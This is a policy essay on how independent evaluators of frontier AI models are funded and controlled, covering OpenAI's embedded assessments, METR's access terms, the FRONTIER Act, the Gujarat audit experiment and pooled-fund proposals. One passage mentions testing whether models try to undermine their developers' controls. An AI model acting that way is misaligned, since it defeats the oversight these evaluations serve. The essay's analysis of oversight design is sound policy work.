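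Other research groups have several sources of income. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists many grants and donations, as well as engagements with Google DeepMind that include model evaluations.

### What developers control besides the money

In November 2026 OpenAI announced its first "embedded" assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, has published its terms in detail, which show how much a developer can control without paying anyone.

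According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organization nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project. OpenAI will provide the computing power, devices and workspace. It must also approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to cut non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

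Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the project but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

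METR has been unusually frank about the effects of depending on developers for access. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But each could withdraw without outsiders knowing until it approved the release of its own information.

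METR acknowledged that needing good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some of its later decisions. It objected to relatively few of the companies' cuts. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers who wanted to know which company was most careless would have learned less than METR knew.

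Companies have sometimes had even more control. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the account.

An evaluator that refuses developers' cash can raise money elsewhere, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* notes that METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is almost five times what CAISI had for 2026, though the commitments may cover several years. METR still needs each developer's consent to see inside the company, so a legal right of access would give it more independence than replacing the free tokens with money.

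### What the law would require

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of private check at the federal level. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

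The ban on payment by result wouldn't stop a developer from changing auditors. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million a year and usually keeps a client for five years. The bill would protect the first year's fee, but an unhappy developer could still hire someone else the following year, and the auditor would lose the other $12 million.

Another limit of the yearly audit is that a developer with a weak safety plan could pass by following it. The bill therefore has a second requirement for companies that, over three years, have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety plan and safeguards were adequate.

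The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. That would make it harder for a developer to suppress a bad report. The developer would also have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. METR has no right to such access, so an IVO would have less reason than METR to withhold criticism to keep its access.

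The bill is vaguer about IVOs' income, since its ban on payment by result appears only in the provision on yearly audits. For IVOs, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have to confirm that each applicant was independent of the AI industry. An IVO might get nearly all its revenue from AI developers, so the Under Secretary would have to explain in those rules how a company that relied on the industry for income could count as independent. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent in practice.

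An IVO would also have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. This would not apply if the IVO had found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and seen the developer fail to make it. But that exception might lead an IVO to list every conceivable concern so that it could later say it had warned the developer. Fear of lawsuits would add little pressure, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

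If the bill became law, its audits would probably replace Illinois's, since it would override state auditing rules.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a randomized experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid them directly.

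Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly selected 233 of the 473 plants in their sample for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these "back-checks".

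Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms.

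Although reported pollution rose, the plants' actual pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the most serious penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

The experiment doesn't show which change made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Random assignment might have been enough, since a plant couldn't replace its auditor. The back-checks might also have worked alone, because auditors knew they could be caught lying. Testing every combination of random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each, too few to detect anything but large effects. Including the accuracy bonus would have raised the number of groups to 16.

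The evidence therefore comes from a much stronger system than a law that copied only the central pool would create. AI testing also lacks some of the conditions that made the package work. Pollution auditors and back-checkers could measure the same chimney with the same accepted method, but two honest AI evaluators can disagree about a model because one found a better way to bring out its abilities. A mismatch would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that exceeded the limits. If a developer faced no consequences for a bad result, more honest reports might not make its models safer.

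### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change in the bond market gives clearer evidence of the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, used to earn their money by selling those judgments to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For four years, Moody's depended on issuers while S&P still depended on investors.

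*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' views of the same bonds.

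S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, namely those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower credit quality, whose issuers would benefit most from a better rating. Another possible explanation is that issuers gave S&P more information once they were customers, but that would less easily explain why the size of the expected fee mattered.

The study covers only one change in how one agency was paid, and a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But S&P didn't adopt random assignment or back-checks at the same time, so the study is more direct evidence about the effect of who pays than the Gujarat experiment is.

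Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. The AI equivalent would be for hospitals, banks and insurers to buy evaluations of the models they planned to use, but this would be hard to sustain. One common explanation for why the agencies switched to charging issuers is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. News that a model can break into hospital networks would spread even faster, so most hospitals could wait for somebody else to buy the report.

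### The case for direct payment

The most obvious practical advantage of direct payment is speed. OpenAI agreed to independent audits at the White House on September 29, 2026 and announced its four assessors 48 days later. Congress did not settle CAISI's budget until more than three months into the 2026 fiscal year. A private contract needs no appropriation, and a developer can expand it when a new model causes unexpected concern.

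Private evaluators can also pay more. Thomas's estimate of a top AI engineer's pay is about five times the salary that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI's technical staff. An evaluator that charges developers a market price can raise its fees when salaries rise, while a nonprofit has to find more donors. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring as AI companies' pay soared. Apollo Research gave a similar reason for becoming a company. It expected demand for its work to keep growing and thought it would struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit.

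Several competing evaluators may also find more problems than a single government team would. At OpenAI, Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will examine a large training run for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed, and Transluce will check how good those tests are. Goodfire will study how models work internally. If CAISI did all this with one set of methods, a mistake in those methods could affect every result.

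However, competition improves testing only if buyers want good tests. The auditors in Gujarat competed too, but the plants they audited had no reason to pay extra for accurate reports. A developer might choose a strict evaluator if its customers or insurers wouldn't trust any other kind. Otherwise, evaluators are likely to compete on price and convenience. Apollo Research itself mentions the risk of a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality.

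Private evaluators may be quick to hire staff, but they don't necessarily need less time for a good test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long developers gave outside testers before release. The nonprofit SecureBio had eight days to assess early versions of GPT-5.5. Apollo, a private evaluator, and AISI, a government one, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the developer's release date limited both. Developers can also more easily refuse extra days to an evaluator they are paying.

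### A fund between developers and evaluators

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would keep private evaluators but reduce developers' power over them. It would cover companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These companies would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the evaluators. According to MINT Research, Brundage also mentioned pooled industry funding when asked how auditing could grow.

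ARI doesn't think a healthy market for private evaluators exists yet, so government examiners would do all the examinations in the first phase. The government would then certify, one type of risk at a time, that enough competent private evaluators were available. In the second phase, the government and an evaluator chosen by the developer would both examine each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one private evaluator and the government would assign another. The government would always do a share of the examinations itself.

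ARI would let private evaluators check only whether a developer was following its safety plan. The government would always decide whether the plan was good enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that more important judgment to IVOs, subject to government oversight.

The fund would have less effect where the developer still chose the evaluator. Money would pass through the regulator, but a strict evaluator could still lose its next assignment. The fund would better protect evaluators assigned by the government, who wouldn't depend on the developer for work or payment. They would also provide a check on evaluators chosen by the developer. A marked difference between the two evaluators' findings would lead to a review, and an evaluator that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. However, evaluators might avoid reporting unusual findings that they expected the other evaluator to miss.

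ARI would also limit how much of an evaluator's revenue could come from any one developer. With so few developers, the limit would have to be high. An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. With only two, it would get at least half from one of them. Only evaluators with other business, such as testing AI systems for banks, could meet a 15% limit. ARI says the limit should depend on the size of the market, but doesn't suggest a figure.

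The same shortage of evaluators would limit regular rotation. If only two accredited evaluators could test for biological weapons risk, a developer would keep returning to the same two. An evaluator that annoyed the developer could still lose work whenever the developer chose between them.

The table compares these plans with the Gujarat system and with a government tester funded by a user fee:

| | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act's IVOs | ARI's third phase | Fee-funded government tester |
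|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance | The developer | The developer chooses one, the government another | The law |
| Who pays the evaluator | A central pool | The developer | A fund run by the regulator | The government, using developers' fees |
| Who checks the work | Independent staff, at random | The government can order a repeat | The government and a second evaluator | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
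| What an inaccurate evaluator risks | Lower pay in the second year | Its license | Its accreditation, and possibly lawsuits | Criticism from Congress or its own managers |

### A pooled fund or a government tester

A fee-funded government tester would be more independent of any single company than an evaluator the developer chose under ARI's plan. But the administration could interfere with it, as it did with CAISI in 2026. Several private evaluators would be harder to silence, though officials could still pressure them by controlling their accreditation, some of their assignments and the fund that paid them.

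Neither arrangement is clearly faster. A government team could start as soon as a model arrived, while a pooled system would first have to assign an evaluator and check for conflicts of interest. Private evaluators would be more useful when several models arrived together. ARI expects the government to need them mainly because of the amount of work rather than a lack of skill.

Private evaluators would probably attract more AI specialists because they pay more. But a government tester has better access to intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do, and that can determine which tests matter. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which could narrow the salary gap without making the testers private.

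The need for secrecy is a reason to have the government run some tests. The White House framework's cyber benchmarks are classified, so a private evaluator would need security clearances and a secure site to use them. Each additional organization with access to an unreleased model also gives spies another target. But a government tester may classify more than it needs to, and the public can't easily tell when it does. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish redacted versions of IVOs' reports, and the Commerce Department could review redactions that officials considered excessive.

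The cost depends on how often tests overlap. ARI's plan covers five types of risk. If five developers each had two private evaluators for each type, one round would require 50 examinations. At $500,000 each, they would cost $25 million, about 0.02% of the five developers' combined revenue in the earlier example. That is close to the $22 million a year the enlarged CAISI would spend on running tests and following AI progress. But the $25 million would cover only one round, and the government would also have to supervise the evaluators and do its own share of examinations.

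Even with a pooled fund, a government tester would still need funding. Under ARI's plan, government examiners might remain the only examiners if a good private market never developed. ARI calls for "dedicated funding" for them but doesn't say whether it should come from taxpayers or developers.
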